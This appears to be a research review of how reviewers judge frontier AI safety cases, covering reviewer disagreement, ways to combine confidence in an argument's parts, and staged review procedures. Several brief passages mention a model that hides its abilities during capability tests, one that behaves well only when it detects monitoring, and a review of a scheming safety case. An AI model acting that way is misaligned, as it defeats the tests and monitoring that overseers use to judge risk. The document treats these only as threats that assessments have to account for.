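The nine who named subjectivity were concerned that different practitioners reach different results, whether or not they use numbers. One said that if he and the interviewer rated the same argument, "you put totally different numbers, and then who do we trust?" Eleven of the 13 critics of numerical methods knew of such methods but had not applied them to a real system. Of the two participants who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The critics do have some support from work that Diemert and colleagues cite. Patrick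 Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in published numerical methods and mostly failed or got implausible results.

This interview testimony cannot show how often reviewers differ or by how much, because the participants never judged the same safety case. Even the figure of nine is hard to interpret, because the questions were open-ended and the other ten may not have thought of subjectivity. The participants also came from three researchers' professional networks and may not represent the field.

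The study's only real measurement of disagreement concerns its own researchers. Two analysts independently labeled each passage of the transcripts by topic, choosing from about 60 labels. On average, they agreed on 57% of the labels for a passage, and on 97% after discussing their differences. Someone who saw only the final labels would think the passages had been easy to classify. Similarly, when reviewers of a safety case confer before writing their report, the report can make the case seem easier to judge than it was.

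### Scoring AI security

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published rubric and the same frozen evidence to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores to 18 of the 30 items, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on the remaining item.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

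kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For graded scores, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The two assessors' kappa was 0.58 when the penalty for disagreement grew in proportion to the gap between their scores, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap. Both figures describe the same 30 pairs of scores, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers weighted it.

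The assessors disagreed mostly when the documentation described a safeguard but nothing in the files proved it was in force. For example, the documentation might describe vulnerability scans, but no automatic check stopped developers from releasing code that had not passed one. Two assessors could agree on what the documentation said and still disagree about whether a description counts as evidence. After discussion, the assessors gave doubtful items the lower score.

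This task was easier than reviewing a safety case because the items were narrow, the rubric was fixed, and nobody had to decide whether an entire system was safe. The assessors still disagreed on two items in five, so reviewers of a full safety case will probably disagree more often. One pair of assessors and 30 items are too few to estimate how much more often.

### Two committees, one paper

Machine-learning researchers have measured disagreement about whole verdicts on a much larger scale. In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference and ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

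*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment. Two committees reviewed each of 882 papers without knowing that anyone else was reviewing it. They disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers (23%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The observed disagreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35, compared with roughly 0.3 in 2014.

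The 23% disagreement rate could be adjusted up or down. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the rate is 27%. But many of the papers were borderline, and the rate falls to 16% if we exclude splits where a committee had marked its decision as one that could move up or down. Still, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

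Acceptance, the rarer verdict, was less reliable than rejection. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but would have accepted only 15% of those that the other rejected. For the most prestigious slots, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. In safety case reviews, refusal may well be the rarer verdict, since developers have good reason to submit only cases they expect to pass. A second reviewer would then be more likely to reverse a refusal than an approval, so a developer could easily dismiss a refusal as bad luck.

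Committees could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. As in Greenwell and colleagues' study, people agreed much less on where the problems were than on an overall rating. This makes sense because everyone has to give a rating, whereas a problem goes unreported unless someone notices it.

Harsh and lenient reviewers are an obvious explanation for split decisions, but Cortes and Lawrence found that they explain little. They used about 6,000 review scores to fit the model

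score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General leniency, at 0.24, accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. About half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. A regulator that corrected only for differences in leniency would leave most of the noise in place.

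Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. In Cortes and Lawrence's example, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other and choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, though they did correlate among rejected ones. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are a crude measure of quality. If the same is true of safety cases, reviewers may be fairly good at rejecting poor ones and much worse at telling an adequate case from an almost adequate one.

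Conference review differs from safety review in ways that limit the comparison. The committees chose roughly the best quarter of the papers and valued novelty, which is irrelevant to a safety case. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier, which may have skewed the results. The experiments still show that knowledgeable people with the same document and instructions can often reach opposite decisions, and that experts who see only one verdict cannot tell when another group would have decided differently. They do not establish that reviewers would split on 23% of safety cases.

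### Grading medical evidence

GRADE, a scheme medical researchers use to rate the quality of evidence, is closer to how reviewers weigh evidence in a safety case. Reviewers look at all the studies on a question, such as whether steroids keep infants with bronchiolitis out of hospital, and grade the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the grade if, for instance, the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, measure the effect imprecisely or address a slightly different question.

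In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) tested the scheme on three large reviews of medical studies. Two experienced raters independently graded the evidence in each. Kappa for overall quality was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, the raters agreed 58% of the time, and kappa was undefined because one rater had given every item the same grade.

Agreement varied much more between the parts of the scheme. Kappa in the three reviews was 0.84, 0.37 and 0.79 for whether studies contradicted one another, but 0.18, 0.19 and 0.21 for precision. The raters could often judge contradictions using a standard statistic with rough cut-offs, where results above 50% were inconsistent and those below 20% were consistent. They could not judge precision without knowing how large an effect would matter to patients, and some areas of medicine had no accepted answer.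 Reviewers of frontier AI usually have no accepted answer about how large an effect matters either.

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) got better results in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. They trained ten students and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE, and asked each to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the students' unaided ratings scored 0.31 and the experts' 0.27, so the experts agreed with one another no better than the students did. With GRADE, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.72. The improvement is large, though everyone used GRADE second and so had already thought about the evidence once.

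Other studies of GRADE fall between these results. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) describe its reliability as ranging from "fair" to "substantial", depending partly on the raters' experience. Agreement can also depend on who is paired with whom. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), one reviewer graded evidence alongside three different colleagues, and kappa for the three pairs was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. In *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues tested a related American scheme and found that reliability varied with the complexity of the evidence.

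Reviewers may find it harder to agree about AI safety cases than about medical evidence. Šuster and colleagues note that "indirectness", or whether evidence applies to the question at hand, seems to take the most judgment to assess. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is indirect, since it comes from proxies. Medical raters can also draw on decades of agreement about what makes a good trial.

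### Facts, standards of proof and acceptable risk

These statistics don't show what the reviewers disagreed about. Two reviewers who reach different verdicts on a safety case may disagree about the facts, how much proof a claim needs, or how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer claims its monitoring would detect any serious misuse of a model within a day. If one reviewer believes this and another does not, they disagree about a fact, and a realistic trial of the monitoring might settle it. Now suppose both think the claim is 80% likely to be true, but one accepts 80% and the other requires 95%. They disagree only about the standard of proof. Finally, suppose both are sure that the monitoring works and that the remaining chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 a year. If they disagree about whether the model's benefits justify this risk, further tests of the monitoring would not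 settle it.

Some of the split decisions at NeurIPS occurred because one committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed, but this was probably not the main cause. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, members said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. If overlooked errors had caused most splits, more members should have changed their minds after seeing the other reviews. This evidence is limited, though, because members chose whether to reply and people do not like to admit mistakes.

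The AI security assessors could both read what the documentation said, so they disagreed mainly about standards of proof. Some of Hartling and colleagues' raters also disagreed about standards of proof, as some thought a single study was enough for a grade of "low", while others would have given "very low".

Acceptable risk is the hardest of these to study, because most experiments examine only judgments about the quality of the evidence. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* reports an exception, an early pilot trial of GRADE in which 17 judges worked from the same 12 summaries of medical evidence. Their agreement about the quality of the evidence ranged from none beyond chance to a kappa of 0.82, depending on the question. They agreed fairly well about which outcomes mattered most, but poorly about the balance of benefits and harms. This suggests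 that reviewers who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do about it.

Standards of proof and acceptable risk are easy to confuse because one partly depends on the other. Someone who thinks a wrongful approval would be terrible will want more proof before approving. In a simple model with two possible mistakes, a reviewer should approve only if the probability that the system is safe exceeds

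cost of wrongful approval / (cost of wrongful approval + cost of wrongful refusal)

A reviewer should require 90% confidence that a model is safe if wrongful approval is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad. Reviewers who argue about whether the evidence is "strong enough" may therefore be disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much the public would lose if the developer withheld a useful model, and engineers have no special authority on those questions.

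Separating disagreement about how likely harm is from disagreement about how much risk is acceptable also matters when reviewers reach the same verdict. Suppose that Anna thinks a model is very unlikely to cause harm but would tolerate almost no risk, while Mark thinks harm is more likely but would tolerate much more risk. Both might approve the model, and a study of verdicts would count them as agreeing. If a new test then led each of them to double their estimate of the risk, Anna might withdraw her approval and Mark might not.

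## How do doubts about the parts limit confidence in the whole?

A reviewer of a safety case has to judge many claims, and in a strict argument the conclusion is secure only if all of them hold. Slight doubts about each claim can therefore add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. How fast they add up depends on how the doubts are related, which the reviewer also has to judge.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

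Barrett and colleagues worked through the arithmetic for one claim in the hacking case, that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Each of the claim's three sub-claims (detection, revision of the safety case, and shutdown) has its own evidence and a warrant linking that evidence to the sub-claim. A fourth warrant links the three sub-claims to the seven-day limit. A reviewer must therefore supply seven probabilities, three for the sub-claims given their evidence and four for the warrants.

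Suppose the seven parts are independent, meaning that if the reviewer learned that one was false, her confidence in the others would not change. She can then multiply:

confidence in the whole = c1 × c2 × ... × c7

If the first of two parts holds 90% of the time, and the second holds in 90% of those cases, both hold 81% of the time.

The other rule works with doubt, which is 100% minus confidence. The whole fails if at least one part fails, and the chance of that can't exceed the individual doubts added together:

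doubt about the whole ≤ d1 + d2 + ... + d7

The sum of the doubts may be too high, because it counts twice any case in which two parts fail together, but it can't be too low. Subtracting it from 100% gives a minimum level of confidence in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the sum of doubts can be used even when the claims are correlated. Barrett and colleagues, who were applying their method, mistakenly write that this lower bound also depends on independence.

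Barrett and colleagues first tried both rules with made-up inputs, including 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown. The product rule gave about 20% for the whole. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a minimum of zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%. They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole. Under the product rule, each of the seven parts needs the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the doubts about the seven parts can total only 5%, so each part needs 99.29%.

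Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, some of which concern future events. The seven parts are also only a fragment of the hacking case. Under the product rule, a case with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each part to reach the same 95% overall.

### How small disagreements grow

Suppose Anna is 99% sure of each of the seven parts and Mark is 95% sure of each. If they discussed any one part, they would probably say they agreed. Under the product rule, though, Anna is 93% confident in the whole and Mark is 70% confident. If approval requires 90%, Anna approves the case and Mark does not. They can't resolve this by looking for a single part they disagree about, because they disagree slightly about all seven.

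Small disagreements about the parts produce a large disagreement about the whole only when they go in the same direction. A reviewer who gives each of seven parts 97% ends up at 80.8% for the whole. One who gives three parts 99%, three parts 95% and the last 97% ends up at 80.7%, because the differences almost cancel. But lowering every part from 97% to 95% reduces the total to 70%.

This could make general leniency matter more in safety cases than in the conference reviews that Cortes and Lawrence studied, where it explained only about 9% of the variation in scores. A reviewer's opinions of particular parts partly cancel out over many judgments, while her leniency pushes them all in the same direction. If the proportions from that study carried over, leniency would cause more of the variation in reviewers' totals than opinions of particular parts once a case had six or more parts. That is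 a guess from a very different task, but it suggests that leniency shouldn't be ignored just because it explains little of the variation in single judgments.

### When doubts are linked

Both rules describe special cases. The product is exact if the doubts are independent, and the sum of doubts is exact if no two parts ever fail together. At the other extreme, the parts might stand or fall together, in which case the reviewer can be as confident in the whole as she is in the part she trusts least. With seven parts, the difference can be large:

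| Confidence in each part | Parts fail together | Parts are independent | No two parts fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 48% | 30% |

Barrett and colleagues note that their three sub-claims are probably linked, because the same people, budget and research may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. A team will tend to do all three well or all three badly. In that case the product rule is too pessimistic. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which covers the reliability of multi-component systems, confirms that multiplying is conservative when every part has to work and the parts tend to succeed or fail together.

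However, a shared budget could have the opposite effect. If money spent on monitoring is taken from emergency drills, strong monitoring makes a weak shutdown procedure more likely, and the product rule will be slightly too optimistic. A reviewer who doesn't know which effect is stronger can use the sum of doubts instead, which is safe either way. But if she is only 90% confident in each part, she can conclude only that her confidence in the whole should be at least 30%.

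Both rules also penalize thoroughness. Suppose a developer replaces one vague warrant, which a reviewer rated at 95%, with five specific ones that she rates at 98% each. Together the five come to 90%, so the more careful argument gets the lower score. Perhaps the reviewer was too generous before, when she had not seen all the assumptions behind the vague warrant, or perhaps she was too harsh afterwards, because few people can tell 98% from 99%. The arithmetic is the same either way. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but this makes assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

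In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use because the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument. Under their new method, the assessor must decide why a step has several sub-claims before calculating anything. Sub-claims that cover different circumstances require a different calculation from sub-claims that address the same worry in different ways, as when a developer both tests a program and analyzes its code without running it. In theLatter case, confidence can increase from one level of the argument to the next. The old rules remain correct for some steps.

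### Doubt about a very strong claim

Sometimes a claim already contains a probability, such as "this system fails at most once in 10,000 uses". A reviewer who is not certain of the claim then has to combine that probability with their own confidence that the claim is true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British nuclear regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor.

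Sizewell's main protection system, which ran on software, was originally supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because it had a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. According to Bishop and colleagues' reconstruction, part of the reasoning was that people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could claim the weaker figure of one in 1,000 and treat it as certain.

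To check this reasoning, Bishop and colleagues ask how bad things could be, given only what the assessor has said. Suppose she is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most p. In the worst case, the probability is exactly p if she is right, and the system always fails if she is wrong. Her overall probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

If p is 0.0001 and x is 0.01, this comes to about 0.0101. That is roughly 100 times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

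| Claimed limit on failure (p) | Confidence in the claim (1 − x) | Worst-case probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.0101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% | 0.0010 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 0.0100 |

The reasoning at Sizewell was therefore sound only for someone who was at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, or who was willing to assume something about how bad the system could be if the claim was false. The last row shows that making the claim 100,000 times stronger barely improves the worst case if confidence in it stays the same. But small differences in confidence matter a great deal. If Anna is 99.9% sure of the one-in-10,000 claim and Mark is 99% sure, his worst case is about nine times hers.

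Testing reduces only some of the doubt. According to Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resembled real use and the testers would have noticed any failure. Twice as many demands would justify 99.99% confidence. But if a reviewer is only 95% sure that those conditions held, and gives the tests no credit otherwise, doubling the number of tests raises her confidence only from about 94% to 95%.

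A system that misses its target won't necessarily fail every time, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use a milder worst case. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight, and is sure that the true figure is no worse than one in 1,000. The upper bound on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight is then about one in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claimed figure. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful assessments proved badly wrong. In his slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini says that the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong", though he and his coauthors also think the errors are usually not very dangerous. They recommend fallback claims,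 so that an assessor who rejects the strongest claim still has a weaker one to rely on.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a more general answer to the complaint that such bounds are too pessimistic. These bounds are only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. An assessor who finds a bound too pessimistic can add another belief, such as a limit on how badly the system could fail, but must also defend that belief.

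Safe operation also improves the bound, because a system that failed every time would soon be noticed. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Her worst-case probability of failure starts at 0.0105, about 21 times that limit, but after 50 demands without a failure it falls to 0.00057, close to the limit. Stronger claims require more demands. In the 2024 paper, someone who is 80% confident of a one-in-100,000 limit needs about 1,000 demands without an accident before her bound reaches one in 10,000.

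If the system fails, the developer may repair the fault and restart the count from zero. The 2025 paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. AI developers face the same choice when they patch a model that has failed a safety test and run the test again.

Operating experience will probably help less with frontier AI than with a reactor. A calculation based on that experience is valid only if past use resembles future use and someone notices every failure. A model that behaved well only when it detected monitoring would violate the first condition, and undetected misuse would violate the second. People also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, which is why other industries often introduce new systems in small numbers.

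### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about global catastrophes. When a report says that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader should use is

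P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Bishop and colleagues' original bound is the extreme case of this formula, where failure is certain if the claim is false.

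One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, modeling and calculation. In 1954, for example, the American designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modeling error even though they understood the underlying theory and knew that the stakes were high. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

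The paper's main example is an American particle collider. Before it began operating, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

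The collider's safety argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Since a flaw can be harmless, as this one apparently was, the chance that an argument is flawed is not the same as the chance of disaster.

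When a report gives a figure close to zero, extra uncertainty tends to raise the estimate because almost any alternative is higher, according to Ord and colleagues. They accept that in general it could as easily lower the estimate. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea of it for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine near Geneva. The reader has to fall back on whatever she would have believed without the argument.

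This is a particular problem for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective was a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If a safety case for that objective has a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of such an event if it is flawed must be below one in 100,000 a year. The developer can't get that figure from the safety case, since the figure applies only if the safety case is wrong. Two reviewers could agree about every step in the argument and about how likely it is to contain a mistake, yet one may accept the figure because she already thought such models were almost certainly harmless, and the other may not because he already thought they were dangerous.

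### Separate lines of argument

Ord and colleagues think a separate argument for the same conclusion can help, because it can cover the possibility that the original one is wrong. They give the example of a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, in which multiple arguments would all have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. According to several physical theories, any such black hole would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, our understanding of physics still suggests that black holes of the dangerous kind could not exist. If that is wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

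Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged when it supports one claim with two or more complete lines of reasoning, or legs. Littlewood and Wright (2007) explain the appeal in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*. Two different arguments should justify more confidence together than either does alone, just as two different systems that do the same job should be more reliable together than either is alone. Britain's military safety standard recommended two-legged arguments in 1996 but, as Bishop and colleagues note, did not say how much confidence the second leg should add.

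The answer depends on what the legs have in common. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help a novice hack into a power grid. One leg relies on the model's poor scores in hacking exercises, and the other on a trial in which novices used the model and made little progress. Anna thinks each leg has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong.

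But both legs take for granted that the model was not hiding its abilities. Suppose Anna puts the chance that it was hiding them at 5%, and that this accounts for about half of her doubt about each leg. If the model was hiding its abilities, both legs fail together. Otherwise, each has about a 5.3% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 = 5.3%

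That is five times the figure for independent legs. A third leg with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.0%, and no number of such legs could bring it below 5%. If the shared assumption accounted for all 10% of her doubt, the second leg would add nothing. A leg about catching attackers through monitoring would help more, because monitoring might still work if the model has abilities the tests missed.

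Positive links between parts therefore make the product rule too cautious when every part has to hold, and too generous when one part is there in case another fails. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an example of a system that needs at least two of its three components to succeed. If the components were independent, the system would fail about 34% of the time. With a link of the measured strength between them, one plausible calculation gives about 37%, so the redundancy protects the system slightly less than an assumption of independence would suggest.

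Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording independence as a condition attached to the warrant, because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. A reviewer can then challenge it directly, but she still has to think of what the legs might share. The most dangerous shared assumption may be one that neither she nor the developer has noticed.

### Do more elaborate calculations help?

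Some researchers have tried to overcome the limits of the simple rules with methods that represent links between claims or separate ignorance from disbelief.

In a Bayesian network, each claim or source of doubt is a node, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly affects. Two nodes with no arrow between them are independent, either outright or once other nodes are taken into account. The assessor states how probable each node is under every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it, and software calculates the rest. Anna could add a node for "the model hides its abilities" with arrows to both legs of the hacking argument, and the network would then handle the shared assumption correctly. But she would have to supply many judgments. A claim that depends on seven yes-or-no parts needs 128 probabilities, one for each combination, so assessors often use a simplifying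 formula instead of judging each one separately.

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes doubt due to conflicting evidence from doubt due to a lack of evidence. A reviewer who says she is 50% confident in a claim may have strong evidence on both sides or none at all. In a common version of the theory, she divides her opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. With no evidence, she would assign everything to uncertainty, while with strong but conflicting evidence she might assign 45% to belief, 45% to disbelief and 10% to uncertainty. Further rules combine the opinions on individual claims into opinions on the claims they support.

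*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or methods derived from it, and one used weighted averages. Most included a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two had any empirical assessment.

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, tried to reproduce each example and then looked for a case in which the same technique gave an implausible answer. Where they could, they changed the original example only slightly, to avoid being accused of misusing the technique. They reproduced the examples for ten of the 12 proposals, so the earlier remark that they mostly failed at this was too harsh. The counterexamples they found for nine of those ten are more damaging. They found none for the two proposals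 whose examples they did not reproduce, but this is little evidence in favor of those proposals.

One of the Bayesian proposals calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification, which says what the program should do, and confidence in the proof that the program meets it. This formula can give too much confidence. If an assessor has very high confidence in the proof and very low confidence in the specification, equal weights give a moderate average. Her confidence should be low, because even a flawless proof that a program meets a wrong specification is no reason to trust the program.

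A counterexample shows that a technique is unreliable in some cases, not that it is worse than unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might still do better on average, but say its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to prove it. Nobody has a set of frontier AI safety cases with known outcomes on which to run such a study.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. An assessor has to establish that the argument is logically sound and search for defeaters before she calculates anything, so she does not need the numbers to detect bad reasoning. This is a sensible division of labor, but the claim that it avoids the counterexamples is the inventors' own. The results also still depend on the probabilities people enter, and how to obtain those is a problem for review procedures.

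The better defense of the numbers is that producing them exposes weak points. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible figures, but concluded that trying can improve a safety case. A reviewer who has to give a probability for every warrant can't overlook one. The calculation also shows where more work would help most. In Barrett and colleagues' example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would increase confidence in the whole by half, from about 20% to 30%. Raising confidence in revision from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. Under the product rule, these proportions are the same whatever values a reviewer gives the other parts. Anna and Mark could therefore disagree widely about the total and still agree that the developer should improve its monitoring first.

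Stating confidence in words also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also mention the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not take enough account of engineers' worries about how the seals would perform in cold weather.

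## Which review procedures reduce error and disagreement?

Every calculation of confidence in a safety case starts from probabilities that people supply, and it covers only the doubts that someone has thought of. Some review procedures help reviewers find more of the flaws in a safety case, and others make their judgments less biased or less noisy.

### Reviewing an argument in stages

A reviewer who opens a long safety case and starts looking for mistakes may spend her time on whatever she notices first. In 2007 the safety engineer Tim Kelly proposed going through the argument in a fixed order instead. A version of his method appears in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, is a professional network, and GSN (Goal Structuring Notation) is a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram that connects each claim to its support. The reviewer takes five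 steps:

1. Identify the claims, assumptions and evidence, and how they fit together.
2. Check the form of the argument, looking for circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence with no clear role.
3. Ask whether the developer has defined its terms and explained its reasoning well enough for anyone to judge it.
4. Criticize the argument by asking whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.
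5. Audit the evidence, checking that it exists, that it supports the claims, and that competent people and reliable tools produced it.

The early steps are easier, and software can do part of step 2. Even so, step 1 can be slow, because reviewers often have to do what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. SCSC advises reviewers to stop if a step goes badly, because the problem will distort the later steps. For example, an argument that seems weak at step 4 may only be badly explained, which is a problem for step 3. Conversely, a generous reviewer might fill in the missing explanation and approve an argument that the developer never made.

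For step 4, SCSC lists six features of an argument to examine. Applied to the hacking case, they might turn up problems like these:

| Feature | Possible problem |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | The claim is about all infrastructure, but the tests covered only power grids. |
| Dependency | Two sets of tests look separate but share the same flawed exercises. |
| Definition | The claim applies only to users who follow the developer's rules. |
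| Directness | The developer describes its careful procedures instead of showing what the model can do. |
| Relevance | The scores come from an earlier version of the model. |
| Robustness | The model scored just below the danger mark, so a small error would change the result. |

Reviewers still have to interpret these features. SCSC notes that narrowly passing a deliberately pessimistic test may be more convincing than comfortably passing an optimistic one. It also asks reviewers to name the specific problem, because a developer can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument". Specific comments also make it easier to see whether two reviewers who both reject a case have the same objection.

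*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes one simpler version of this procedure, the iTest method, in which reviewers take each step of the argument separately and check whether its form is proper, its premises are acceptable, its reasoning is acceptable, and accepting the conclusion is justified. Developers can also check their own work before anyone else sees it. In *The Argument is Ready for Review…*, Spriggs (2012) started a checklist for reviewers of GSN arguments and recommended that authors always use it too.

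A fixed set of questions should reduce noise, because reviewers at least look for the same things. It does less to reduce bias, because a reviewer who trusts the developer can complete all five steps and give the developer the benefit of the doubt at each one.

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case put more effort into forming its own view of the system. It followed Assurance 2.0 and guidance for Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), another notation for safety cases. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers first studied the method, then each read the case alone and wrote down any concerns. Together they worked out what the case covered and which decision it supported, modeled the system, and mapped ways it could cause severe harm. Checking the developer's logic and evidence was only part of their remaining work.

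One recommendation is that reviewers decide for themselves how the system could cause harm, how much risk remains and which parts of the argument are weakest before they read the developer's answers. This reduces bias, because a reviewer who has already listed five ways the system could cause harm will notice if the developer discusses only three. The disadvantage is the time required, as one round of review took about four person-months. The review team noted that it could instead have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

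### Searching for defeaters

A reviewer can also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Suppose a developer cites low test scores as evidence that its model cannot help people hack into a power grid. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that someone has already used the model for such a hack. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as half of the test records being missing. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim, such as the test exercises being nothing like a real power grid.

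It matters whether a reviewer objects to the evidence or to what the developer infers from it. SCSC warns that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the real problem is the inference. If Mark complains about the test records and they turn out to be complete, the developer may think it has answered him, although his real worry was about the exercises.

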